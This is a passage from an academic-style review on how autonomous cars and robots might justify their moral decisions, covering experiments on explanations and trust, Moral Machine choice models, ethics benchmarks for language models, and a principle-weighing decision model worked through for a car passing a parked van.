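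Other results are less encouraging. Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, identified five ways of explaining a robot's behaviour: it acts to advance itself, to advance others, or to do what is good, logical or normal. They had a robot explain morally ambiguous behaviour in these terms. When participants saw the robot on video, the type of explanation did not significantly affect their moral judgements or trust. When participants saw it in person, they assigned it less responsibility for behaviour bearing on liberty and oppression if it appealed to what is normal, but their trust did not change significantly.

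The conflict with Phillips and Malle may arise because a frame is so general. "The car did what was good" would not have helped the injured woman either. A justification names the particular value that took priority, so people can judge whether it should have.

People also find some conduct hard to justify. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors*, asked people about robots that deceive. Participants offered the fewest justifications for robots that hid something about themselves, and in those cases they were most likely to say that someone other than the robot was also involved. People would probably respond similarly to a delivery drone that secretly filmed the gardens beneath it.

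### Who gives the reason

People may judge the same act differently when a machine does it. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) ran three surveys about a missile strike. An AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot had to either fire on a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Seventy-two per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51 per cent about the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norm to all three agents, and more than 80 per cent said the agent should launch the strike.

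Their blame, however, varied with who had decided and whether the decision was to launch or cancel. Malle and colleagues trace this to the justifications people had in mind. A human pilot belongs to a chain of command, and superiors' orders can help justify what the pilot does. People less readily think of a machine as part of that chain, so they explained and justified its actions differently. The role of the chain of command is a plausible inference from the answers. The results on norms also leave out everyone who was uncomfortable judging a machine, about half the sample in the case of the drone.

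A justification must also be one that a machine could plausibly have. Vonasch tested an odd offer, a cookie that came with two dollars. The person or robot making the offer explained it by saying that they had eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible when a robot said it. They suspected hidden costs, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. A car that told the injured woman it had been worried about its passenger would invite the same suspicion.

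Even sensible moral reasons may count for less when they come from software. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, people advised by an AI often questioned its moral authority, including when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This is a practical argument for having a person at the company give the justification if there is time.

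### How wording moves the verdict

*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Scheutz and Malle, 2021) opens with a case much like the crosswalk one. A parked truck hides a pedestrian until an autonomous car can no longer stop, and swerving would endanger other people. The experiment itself is set in a coal mine, where a repairman or a repair robot can divert a runaway train carrying four miners onto a side rail. There the train will hit and kill a single miner and slow down enough for the four to survive.

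In an online study, 199 people judged whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame the agent deserved, from 0 to 100. These were separate questions because an agent in a dilemma may do something wrong without deserving blame, which is also what people claim when they offer an excuse. Diverting the train was judged wrong by 36 per cent, and leaving it alone by 16 per cent. Average blame was 41.6 for diverting it and 21.5 for leaving it alone. It made no difference whether people judged the man or the robot.

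An earlier version of the story presented the single miner's death as a side effect of the rescue instead of the means of slowing the train. In that version, 49 per cent of people called the diversion wrong when a human did it, but only 13 per cent when a robot did. With the new wording, 33 per cent of people who judged the robot first called its diversion wrong, compared with 24 per cent of those who had just judged the human.

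Scheutz and Malle are cautious about the cause, because the new story also included more about saving lives and the old one was ambiguous in places. Whatever the cause, the instability is a problem for anyone who wants to infer moral acceptability from a survey. The four miners and the one miner are in the same danger in both versions, and having just read about a repairman doesn't make a reason better.

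### What people want to hear about driving

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) come closest to the crosswalk case in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a building blocks a blue car's view as it turns right. The car slows, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing.

In the first study, 54 people each watched seven of the scenes and wrote about the blue car in response to four prompts:

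- to describe what it did;
- to explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, which calls for a purpose (a "teleological" explanation);
- to explain how the scene influenced it, which calls for causes (a "mechanistic" explanation);
- to describe changes to the scene that would have made it act differently (a "counterfactual" explanation).

In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 usable explanations, leaving out the plain descriptions. They scored each one from 1 to 5 for how detailed, complete and satisfying it was, and Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the three scores to measure its quality.

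Raters judged explanations that gave purposes or causes slightly better than counterfactual ones, with regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 respectively. The best predictor of an explanation's rated quality was how far raters thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of the prompt that had produced it. Of the plain descriptions, 38 per cent included a purpose even though the prompt had not asked for one. Half of the writers believed that they were explaining a self-driving car and half an ordinary car, but this had no detectable effect on the ratings.

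Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals. In one, a program judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, and people were more satisfied to hear that three units would have kept a driver under the limit than that five units had put the driver over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a self-driving car as an agent with aims, but do not need to treat a simple calculation that way. The form of the counterfactual may matter as well. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" would suit the crosswalk car better than "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped", because it gives the reason for stopping and not only the trigger.

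One of the best-rated answers about the blue car was a justification, since it named a norm and a value: the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians". It scored 4.8, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. But a detailed mechanistic answer about the same scene, which mentioned the waiting pedestrians and the sharpness of the turn, scored 4.78, so the gap between the first two answers is weaker support for Phillips and Malle than it appears.

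Raters said whether an explanation satisfied them, which is different from whether its reasons justified putting somebody at risk. The people who wrote the explanations were guessing from a video, and nobody checked the explanations against a real car's software, so an explanation could score highly and be false.

### Explanations that make people step in

A good explanation can make people less willing to leave a decision to a machine. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), 72 people supervised simulated firefighting robots. A robot might have to choose whether to put out a fire or evacuate a mildly injured victim first. It predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6 and handed the decision to the human if the score passed a threshold. Each participant worked with two robots, one with a threshold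 of 3.5 and a more autonomous one with a threshold of 5.0.

All participants learned the situation, the options and the sensitivity score. A third got nothing more, a third also learned how much each feature contributed to the score, and a third also learned the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust in the robots' morality or capacity. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* found that explainability did affect moral trust, so the evidence is mixed. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that once a robot gives a basic level of information, further explanation adds little trust, and the robot's behaviour matters more.

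People whose explanation gave the consequences overrode the robots' allocations more often than people given either of the other two explanations (effect size 0.34), mostly by taking decisions for themselves. With the more autonomous robot, they did this more often as decisions became more sensitive, while the other groups showed no such trend. Verhagen and colleagues take this as a sign that people were accepting more moral responsibility.

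Even so, the supervisors were far from vigilant. Only 53 per cent noticed any difference between the robots, although one handed over 71 per cent of the decisions and the other 19 per cent. People in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a score of about 4.2. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision that scored 4.2 or higher, the supervisors stepped in only 27 per cent of the time. A remote supervisor of delivery drones could easily be just as passive. If so, "people may be walking in the park" is more useful to her than a chart of how much each sensor reading contributed to the drone's decision.

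### From experiments to real accidents

Experiments like these isolate the effect of an explanation well. If researchers randomly assign people to hear either a justification or only a cause, and those who hear the justification disapprove less, the justification probably made the difference. An operator could reasonably use such results to choose between two honest explanations of the same event, or to stop giving a kind of explanation that nearly everyone rejects.

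These studies show much less about how people respond after a real crash. Participants lost nothing. They read about a mine, watched a cartoon car for a few seconds, or moved icons around a grid, and Verhagen and colleagues recruited theirs from their university and personal contacts. Readers of a written story can take the stated facts as true, whereas the injured woman has to get them from a company that may be facing a lawsuit. She also belongs to a tiny minority, so a justification could persuade 90 per cent of the public and none of the people the cars have hit, who have the strongest claim to an answer. Larger collections of moral judgements would make the public average more precise, but that average still wouldn't show whether the people who were hit accept the justification.

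Attitudes will also shift as these vehicles become familiar. Forlizzi and Voiklis expect people's responses to robots to change as science, industry and the media change the reality of robots in society, and they recommend tracking them over time. A survey from a city with no driverless cars may poorly predict attitudes in a city that has had them for years.

An explanation can do harm by restoring trust in a vehicle that is still unsafe. Most of this research treats recovered trust as a success, and often it is. But suppose the crosswalk car has a fault that makes it ignore parked vans. The company offers a moving justification about the car behind, neighbours forgive it, and parents let their children cross there again, which makes another injury more likely.

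*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations as ways to repair trust. It also describes a study in which no strategy fully restored trust, possibly because the robot kept committing new violations before people had time to recover. People should not fully regain trust in a robot that keeps failing. Gyevnar and colleagues used a better measure, which was whether an explanation helped people judge when to trust the car. Explanations that gave purposes or causes barely improved on counterfactuals by that measure, with coefficients of 0.04 each.

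A more demanding experiment would put people on a street with two cars, one sound and one that ignores parked vans. Each car would have a near miss, followed by an honest explanation. If the explanations worked, people would step out in front of the sound car again but not the other one.

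## Learning what is morally acceptable from human judgements

A company cannot ask a woman in advance which reasons she would accept for the car that will break her leg. It can ask many other people how cars should behave, and build a standard from their answers. For the crosswalk with the parked van, that would take five steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Researchers vary whatever they think might matter, such as the car's speed, how much of the kerb the van hides and how late the passenger is.
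2. Collect verdicts. People say what the car should do in each scenario, or rate how acceptable a manoeuvre is.
3. Fit a model. Statistical software turns the verdicts into weights, such as how many seconds of delay offset a given chance of hitting someone.
4. Combine people. Their weights differ, and the car can only use one set.
5. Apply the result. The car uses the weights on streets that no participant ever considered.

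The first and fourth steps matter more than they seem to. In the first, participants can't give weight to a factor that the researchers left out. In the fourth, the result depends on how the researchers combine people's answers. Suppose 60 out of 100 participants want the car to slow to 45 km/h and the other 40 want it to slow to 20 km/h. A majority vote gives 45 km/h, while the average is 35 km/h, a speed no participant chose. The answers don't show which method is fairer to the pedestrian.

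### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put online in 2016. Visitors chose whether a driverless car should stay on course or swerve when either would kill someone. The site gathered about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries and territories.

The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the car had to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and the victims' number, species (human or pet), age, sex, fitness and social status. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

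Every outcome was certain, so visitors never had to judge how much risk is worth taking to save time, which is the problem at the crosswalk. But the collection is large enough to show in detail how a model extracts weights from choices.

### From choices to weights

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, took about 12.5 million of these decisions, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simplest models give each character a number, called a utility, and add up the utilities on each side to get that side's value, $v$. The probability that a person saves the left side is then

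$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}} + e^{v_{\text{right}}}}$$

If the two sides have equal values, the model predicts an even split. If one side's value is higher by 1, the model predicts that about 73 per cent of people will save that side.

Fitting the model means working backwards from the choices to the utilities. A side's lead is the natural logarithm of the odds that people save it. Suppose researchers put three questions to 100 people:

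- Two adults or one adult? Eighty-two people save the two. The lead is ln(82/18), or about 1.5, and the sides differ by one adult, so an adult is worth 1.5.
- One adult or one dog? Seventy-three save the adult. The lead is about 1, so the dog is worth 0.5.
- An adult crossing legally or one crossing illegally? Seventy-three save the one crossing legally, so crossing illegally takes 1 off a side's value.

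The model can now predict answers to a question nobody has asked. Two adults crossing illegally are worth 3 − 1 = 2, and one adult crossing legally is worth 1.5, so the model predicts that about 62 per cent of people would save the pair. No set of numbers fits millions of noisy answers exactly, so logistic regression finds the set that fits best.

Agrawal and colleagues treat the deduction for crossing illegally as a moral principle with its own weight, separate from the utilities of the characters. Their fuller model has another such principle, a penalty for any side that the car must swerve to save.

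### Using an opaque model to improve a readable one

Agrawal and colleagues fitted each model to 80 per cent of the decisions and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every character counts the same | 57.1% |
| One utility for all humans, another for all animals | 63.0% |
| A separate utility for each of 20 kinds of character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus principles about swerving and crossing illegally | 76.3% |
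| Neural network | 77.4% |

The neural network received the same facts about each dilemma as the model above it in the table, but could combine them in any way that improved its predictions. Nobody can tell from its internal numbers why it made a particular prediction. It predicted people's choices slightly better than the readable model, which showed that those choices had some pattern the readable model did not capture. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the dilemmas in which the network did much better.

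In one of these cases, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally and a cat is crossing legally. The network predicted that 80 per cent of people would save the woman, and the readable model predicted 41 per cent. The actual figure was 78 per cent. The toy model above makes a similar mistake, since an adult crossing illegally is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, the same as the dog. People seem to treat a choice between a human and an animal as a special case, in which the traffic signal hardly matters. They did something similar when the two sides differed mainly in age.

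Agrawal and colleagues added six such types of case to the readable model as extra principles, and its accuracy rose to 77.1 per cent. It still missed some patterns, such as people favouring humans over animals much less when all the humans were criminals. But no model could get close to 100 per cent, because people disagree. Where they split 60 to 40, even the best possible model gets 40 per cent of individual choices wrong.

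The network only pulled ahead with more than about 100,000 decisions, so an ordinary laboratory experiment would not have revealed the missing principles.

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, comment that designers of autonomous systems gain little from a model that predicts these choices if nobody can interpret it, whereas explicit features can help people decide how to build and regulate such systems. Readability matters even more if the model has to be used to give reasons. A company whose car followed the network could tell an injured person only that most people would probably have chosen the same. If the car followed the readable model, the company could name the deciding consideration, and the injured person could dispute it. A regulator could also object to a consideration such as "spare the young" before anyone was hurt, and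 someone could delete it because the model lists it separately with its own number.

### Asking about ordinary driving

Veljko Dubljević and colleagues at North Carolina State University ask people about school runs and trips to the vet instead of fatal crashes. They use the agent-deed-consequence model, in which people judge an act by the character and intentions of the person acting, whether the act follows the rules, and its consequences.

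Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested this model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up to get through before it turns red, and either arrives on time or has a minor crash. Each participant read one of the eight possible versions, and one version of a second story about a man driving a cat to an animal hospital. They rated how acceptable each driver's conduct was from 1 to 10.

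All three components affected the ratings. Rule-following accounted for about 10 per cent of the variance, character for 5 and outcome for 4. In the school story, a caring parent who sped up scored 4.6 on average and an abusive one who stopped scored 4.7, so good character roughly made up for breaking the rule. The full model predicted ratings poorly in the cat story, where it explained about 8 per cent of the variance, compared with 49 per cent in the school story.

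The philosophers' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to how they weighed the components. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Dubljević concludes from this that "we can generalize the findings" and sees "tremendous potential for AI training". That was premature, in part because only 37 participants were deontologists (people who judge acts mainly by duties and rules), so the study could easily have missed a difference.

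A larger study has since given a more troubling reason for caution. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) gave slightly adapted versions of the two stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the others watched short computer-generated videos of them. The table shows how many points each component added to the rating.

| Comparison | Text | Video |
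|---|---|---|
| Good rather than bad character | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Following rather than breaking the rule | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No crash rather than a crash | +1.97 | +0.13 |

People who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule more highly than drivers who followed it. This reverses the 2025 result, which came from similar texts and similar readers, and Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. This time the three schools of moral theory were almost equally represented and again made no difference, so the agreement between them looks real. But a car company can't do much with a shared verdict that reverses depending on whether people read the scenario or see it on a screen.

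In a second study, 146 students watched videos in a room with a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect, changing the students' personal ratings by 3.3 points, compared with 0.9 for following the rule and 0.7 for avoiding a crash. The videos may exaggerate the importance of character, because those that Cecchini and colleagues discuss open with striking scenes, such as a parent abusing a child.

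All the drivers in these studies are human, and it isn't obvious what the character of a driverless car would be. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that driving style, such as gentle braking or courtesy at junctions, could stand in for it. But a company could make its cars brake gently and signal pedestrians to cross without making them any better at allowing for someone who might be hidden behind a van.

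Another problem, which Pflanzer and colleagues point out, is that their stories describe what happened rather than what was likely to happen. This lets what philosophers call moral luck affect the ratings. A car that keeps its speed past the van and hits nobody has made the same decision as the car that broke the woman's leg. People who know the outcomes may rate the two differently, but a car has to choose its speed before the outcome is known.

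### Asking for reasons as well as verdicts

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which considerations should count. The participants were all under 35 and were recruited on a campus. They read pairs of scenarios, one about life and death and the other about ordinary driving. In one of the life-and-death scenarios, an empty car's brakes have failed and it is heading for a cashier and a lawyer on a crosswalk. For each scenario, participants rated the relevance of a list of considerations from 1 to 5, explained their answers and could add their own considerations.

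| Consideration | Life and death | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Whether the car obeys the law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Weights learned from fatal dilemmas would therefore be a poor guide to ordinary streets, where people care much more about the law and the car's safety. Social status came last in both columns, though it was the fifth most important factor in the Moral Machine. Gros and colleagues suggest that their students were more progressive, that Europeans and North Americans may differ, and that a forced choice between two deaths may not reflect what people really think. The last suggestion is plausible, because someone who thinks status is irrelevant still has to choose between a doctor and a homeless man, and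 may let status break the tie.

About half the participants thought the list was incomplete. Gros and colleagues used their suggestions to add energy efficiency and harm to the environment, including animals and property.

The researchers intend to score each option with a formula that multiplies every consideration by a weight and adds up the results. But relevance scores can't serve as those weights. A planner can't use scores of 3.91 for physical harm and 2.37 for arrival time to work out how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking someone's leg. Researchers would have to ask people to trade delay against the risk of injury.

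Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about a car stuck behind a cyclist. They separated the behaviour each expert recommended, such as "slow down near pedestrians", from the reason for it, such as "to protect vulnerable road users". They sorted the reasons into thirteen kinds, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, comfort and lower emissions. Some apply directly to the parked van. One expert wanted the car to leave extra room when its view is blocked, and to act in advance even when it isn't sure that anyone is there. Another pointed out that a car which accepted no risk would never move.

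The interviews also separated what the car *will* do from what it *should* do. Several experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist, mostly because of the law and safety, but only one, a specialist in the legal side of automated vehicles, said that it should. A model trained on predictions of what cars do could therefore learn a standard that hardly any of these experts endorsed. Some experts also avoided the dilemma by supposing that a human driver would take control and pass the cyclist, which is impossible in an unmanned vehicle.

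Experts sometimes gave the same reason for opposite actions. One cited safety for staying behind the cyclist, because overtaking is risky, and another cited it for overtaking, because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it. A passenger who hears only that the car acted "for safety" therefore learns very little.

### Delphi and the scoring of language models

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. Some came from Social Chemistry 101, which *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes as a collection of 100,000 situations that people annotated with moral "rules of thumb". Users could type in almost any action and get a verdict. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, but killing a bear to save one's child as acceptable. Users soon got it to rate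 being a white man as more acceptable than being a black woman. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, acknowledges such biases and favours combining learned judgements with explicit moral constraints.

Delphi is now mostly of historical interest, because general-purpose language models give moral verdicts without special training. Researchers have returned to the Moral Machine to score these models. According to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 language models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas in 2025 and found that larger models came closer to average human preferences.

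*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how such a score works. A model judges up to 10,000 generated dilemmas. For each of nine factors, the researchers calculate how much changing that factor alone, such as from old to young, shifts the model's choices on average. They then compare these nine numbers with the corresponding nine for the people who used the Moral Machine. The smaller the distance between the two sets, the better "aligned" the model is.

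Suppose two models match people on eight factors, but one favours high-status pedestrians exactly as much as people do and the other ignores status. The model that ignores status scores worse, even though ignoring it is what Gros and colleagues' participants overwhelmingly wanted.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, had already objected to this use of dilemmas. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a way to measure performance on it, and a benchmark built from the Moral Machine uses survey results as a proxy for moral facts. It measures how far a system agrees with people on average, which LaCroix thinks researchers often mistake for how ethical the system is. Companies have a commercial interest in this confusion because they could advertise a car that scores well on trolley cases as ethical.

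LaCroix also argues that people who use this method misunderstand what dilemmas are for. Foot introduced the trolley case in a discussion of abortion. The case supports the conditional claim that if it seems to you that the driver may steer but nobody may push a bystander, then a difference between duties explains why. On LaCroix's view, a dilemma has no right answer by design, so nobody can use it to mark a machine right or wrong.

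That last claim is too strong, since many philosophers think it really is wrong to push the bystander and reject theories that permit it. But the objection to benchmarks doesn't need the claim, because a dilemma could have a right answer that most people get wrong.

Someone who denies that there are moral facts might reply that public opinion is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts that this may be so, but says researchers should then call what they measure social acceptability, not ethics.

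### From accepted to acceptable

Even a perfect model of people's verdicts describes only what they accept, which the previous section distinguished from what they ought to accept. The data give several reasons to take this difference seriously.

One difficulty is that cultures disagree. Moral Machine users in East Asian and Islamic countries favoured the young less strongly than users elsewhere, while those in Latin America and French-influenced countries had a stronger preference for women and for the fit. Users in poorer countries were more lenient towards people crossing illegally. A company could use different weights in each region, but then an old man's chances of being spared would depend on where he was.

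Some differences in opinion between places are morally harmless. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) describes a driver who pulls out of a side street without waiting for a gap. This is dangerous where other drivers don't expect it, but may be fine where they do, because they make allowances. Local opinion about this manoeuvre therefore affects who gets hurt. Opinions about old people are different, since being hit by a car harms an old man no less in a country that cares less about him.

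The samples are another weakness. Moral Machine users needed internet access and enough interest in the ethics of automated vehicles to visit the site. The other studies mainly asked philosophers, ethicists, students and experts on automated vehicles. None of the studies chose participants to represent people who walk along busy roads because they can't afford a car. Better sampling would fix this, but even a perfectly representative sample would reflect people's prejudices.

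Kim and colleagues apply the concern about prejudice to the Moral Machine. If people in some country cared less about an ethnic minority, weights that faithfully reflected their preferences would build that bias into every car. The designers left race out of their dilemmas, but that was itself an ethical choice, not something they learned from the data. Kim and colleagues think the result is bad anthropology, because it hides a real preference, and unsound ethics, because nobody has examined the preferences that remain.

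Their general objection is that no description of what people do or prefer can by itself establish what anyone *ought* to do. Applied to the crosswalk, the faulty argument would be:

1. Most people would let the car keep its speed past the van.
2. So it is acceptable for the car to keep its speed past the van.

Human judgements show what machines ought to do only with the further premise that machines ought to do what most people prefer. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little, and whole societies have condoned slavery. If designers remove the bad examples from the data, the standard comes from the principles they used to identify them, and they should state and defend those principles.

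The weights in the choice model are called "utilities", but they measure only how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, and people may prefer an outcome out of spite. Utilitarian philosophers use "utility" to mean something valuable in itself, such as happiness.

Kim and colleagues would start from principles and use observation to find out whether an action satisfies them. One principle is that an agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone acted on them. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren on every trip because the siren saves time. If all ambulances did so, drivers might stop giving way, and sirens would no longer save time. A survey of drivers could show whether they would stop giving way, but it couldn't determine whether the principle is right.

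Another of their principles forbids acting on a plan that one must rationally regard as incompatible with other people's legitimate plans, unless they have consented to the risk. For example, a pedestrian dashes into the road while another car follows close behind. Braking might cause a collision, but failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. The driver must therefore brake, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require asking the public.

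The parked van is a harder case for this principle. Driving past it without slowing down is compatible with everyone's plans if nobody is there, so the principle doesn't seem to forbid it, however likely a hidden child is. Kim and colleagues have a further principle for such cases, which requires the action with the greatest expected utility among those the other principles permit. Applying it needs a figure for how bad a broken leg is compared with a two-second delay, which the principle doesn't provide. It's hard to see how anyone could arrive at that figure without asking people.

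This suggests a more modest role for surveys. Kim and colleagues quote the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are "the data of ethics", much as sense-perceptions are the data of science. An astronomer corrects readings for known faults in the telescope. Researchers could similarly discount verdicts that change between text and video, that rest on a mistake about how long slowing down takes, or that depend on caring less about some of the pedestrians. They would then compare the remaining verdicts with plausible principles and revise whichever seemed less secure. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls.

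Kim and colleagues doubt that even experts' intuitions are reliable enough, since experts disagree and irrelevant details sway people's judgements. Those are good reasons to discount many intuitive judgements, but not all of them. Kim and colleagues rely on one themselves when they cite slavery to reject the premise that machines ought to do what people prefer, expecting readers to see that slavery was wrong. They rightly treat that judgement about a particular case as stronger evidence than the general rule.

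Using verdicts as evidence assumes that careful moral judgements are some guide to what is right. This is a moral assumption that no survey can prove. But it is much weaker than assuming that the majority is always right, and a regulator who treats verdicts as evidence can overrule them.

### What verdicts leave out

Even if all these problems were solved and a company had a well-supported standard for what its cars should do, it wouldn't know how to explain what the cars did.

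Gros and colleagues notice this gap in the preference for sparing children among Moral Machine participants. People may have spared a child because children seem less able to get out of the way, or because they think everyone deserves a chance to live to a certain age. Some participants in Gros and colleagues' own study also considered the grief of the victims' families. People with any of these reasons would click the same picture, and the fitted model represents all the reasons with a single number.

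Different reasons for the same choice would make very different explanations. If a car swerves away from a child and hits an old man, his daughter might accept that the child had no chance of moving and her father had some. She could reasonably be outraged to hear that he had already had his share of life. The company can't learn from forty million choices which explanation to give, or which is true of the car.

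A readable model doesn't solve this problem, because it could show that age was the deciding factor but not why age should count. Participants' written reasons are more useful, although they show only what influenced the person making the judgement. To learn which explanations are acceptable, researchers have to ask people to judge different reasons for the same manoeuvre, and include people whom it would put at risk. The experiments on justifications described earlier did some of this, but on a far smaller scale than the Moral Machine.

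## Building explanations from moral principles

Baum, Hermanns and Speith, who devised the hospital robot that must choose between answering a patient's call and recharging, propose a machine that decides by weighing moral arguments for its options and stores those arguments. It can then explain an action with the same reasons it used to choose it. This is more ambitious than having a car company's engineers piece together an explanation from the logs whenever somebody asks. Baum et al. call the model a first version and work it out only for the hospital robot, but it can be applied to the crosswalk quite easily.

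### Principles as filters

The model represents a situation as a list of facts, such as the robot's position, its battery level and what the patient wants. Each complete way of filling in the list is a possible world state. The robot has definite values for some of the facts and probabilities for the rest.

A principle is a rule that marks some options as permissible and others as impermissible in given circumstances. "If the task is urgent, answer the call" is a principle. An ethical policy is a set of principles ranked by how serious it is to violate each, and several principles can share a rank.

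If the robot knew every fact, it could find the highest-ranked principles that apply and discard any option that one of them forbids. It would then choose the remaining option that best serves its ordinary goals, as measured by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Baum and colleagues argue against replacing moral principles with an enormous utility for each saved life. In their example, a robot has enough charge to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to get back to its charger afterwards, and other patients will very probably need resuscitating later. However much utility a life has, the robot may maximise the total by leaving this patient to die. At least some ethicists would say that it ought to stay. Baum and colleagues add that even someone who disagrees should hesitate to build a robot that leaves, because people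 who saw it go would stop trusting it.

### Deciding without all the facts

The filter doesn't work if the robot can't tell whether the task is urgent. Baum and colleagues therefore replace it with a procedure in three steps:

1. Distinguish cases. For every world state that might be the real one, and every principle that applies in it, the system builds an argument: "Suppose the patient needs resuscitating. Urgent calls must be answered. So answering is permissible." The argument's strength is the probability of the case multiplied by the weight of the principle.
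2. Aggregate reasons. For each option, the system adds up the strengths of all the arguments that permit it.
3. Determine the action. The system adds each option's expected utility to its moral total and picks the option with the highest sum. If there is a tie, it picks at random.

As a formula, with the sum running over the arguments that permit the option:

$$\text{score}(\text{option}) = \sum P(\text{case}) \times \text{weight}(\text{principle}) + \text{expected utility}(\text{option})$$

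The arguments form a graph. Arguments from the first step feed into a total for each option, and the totals feed into the decision. The system saves one graph per decision.

Baum and colleagues add an option's moral total to its utility, a choice they defend but don't regard as final. They compare an option with a moral total of 18 and a utility of 3 to one with 10 of each. Addition favours the first by 21 to 20, while multiplication would favour the second by 100 to 54. They prefer addition because they think of reasons as forces that push an agent towards an option, and forces add. They also considered using the moral totals to eliminate options before counting utility. A negligible moral difference could then rule out a far more useful option.

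### The crosswalk in numbers

A simplified version of the crosswalk example needs only two cases, two options and two principles. Let $p$ be the chance that a pedestrian is behind the van. Protecting life has a weight of 100, and keeping traffic moving has a weight of 1.

| Case | Probability | Principle that applies | Option it permits | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is behind the van | $p$ | Protect life | Slow down | $100p$ |
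| Nobody is behind the van | $1-p$ | Keep traffic moving | Keep speed | $1-p$ |

If expected utility is left out, the car slows when $100p$ is greater than $1-p$, or when $p$ is above 1/101, about 1 per cent. The exact wording of the principles has little effect on this threshold. If keeping traffic moving also counted when somebody was behind the van, keeping speed would score exactly 1, and the threshold would be 1/100.

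Suppose the car puts the chance at 2 per cent. Slowing scores 2 and keeping speed scores 0.98, so it slows, and the graph supports this explanation:

"There was a 2 per cent chance that someone was behind the van. If so, the car had to slow down to protect life; otherwise, it should have kept traffic moving. Protecting life counts 100 times as much as keeping traffic moving, so the case for slowing was about twice as strong."

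This explanation is a justification because it identifies the values that the car's action upheld. If the car had estimated the chance at 0.5 per cent, it would have kept its speed, because the comparison would have favoured doing so by 0.995 to 0.5. With this explanation, the woman whose leg the car broke could identify whether she disputes the estimate, the principles or the weight of 100.

However, a person wrote that explanation, and Baum and colleagues leave open how to extract one from the graph automatically. Speith (2023) revises and extends the model in a doctoral thesis, *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, and suggests storing the motivation for each principle in versions for different audiences. After a resuscitation, the robot might cite a cardiac status code and a regulation to a doctor, but tell the patient, "You had a heart attack. Consequently, I tried to resuscitate you."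 Simplifying the whole graph for a patient is harder, and Speith leaves the method to future research.

Expected utility complicates the explanation too. Suppose the passenger's punctuality adds 0.5 to the score for keeping speed. The threshold rises to 1.5/101, or about 1.5 per cent. If an engineer then multiplies all the utilities by ten, the 0.5 becomes 5. Any choice based on utility alone would stay the same, but the threshold rises to about 5.9 per cent, and a car that estimates a 2 per cent chance of a pedestrian no longer slows. Nothing in the model fixes the scale, so an explanation that listed only the moral principles would leave out what changed the decision.

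### Strict rankings and risk limits

If the principles are weighted, enough minor reasons can outweigh a major one. Designers can prevent this by ranking the principles strictly, so that a lower principle matters only when the options tie on every higher one. If protecting life strictly outranks keeping traffic moving, the car slows whenever $p$ is above zero, even if it is one in a million.

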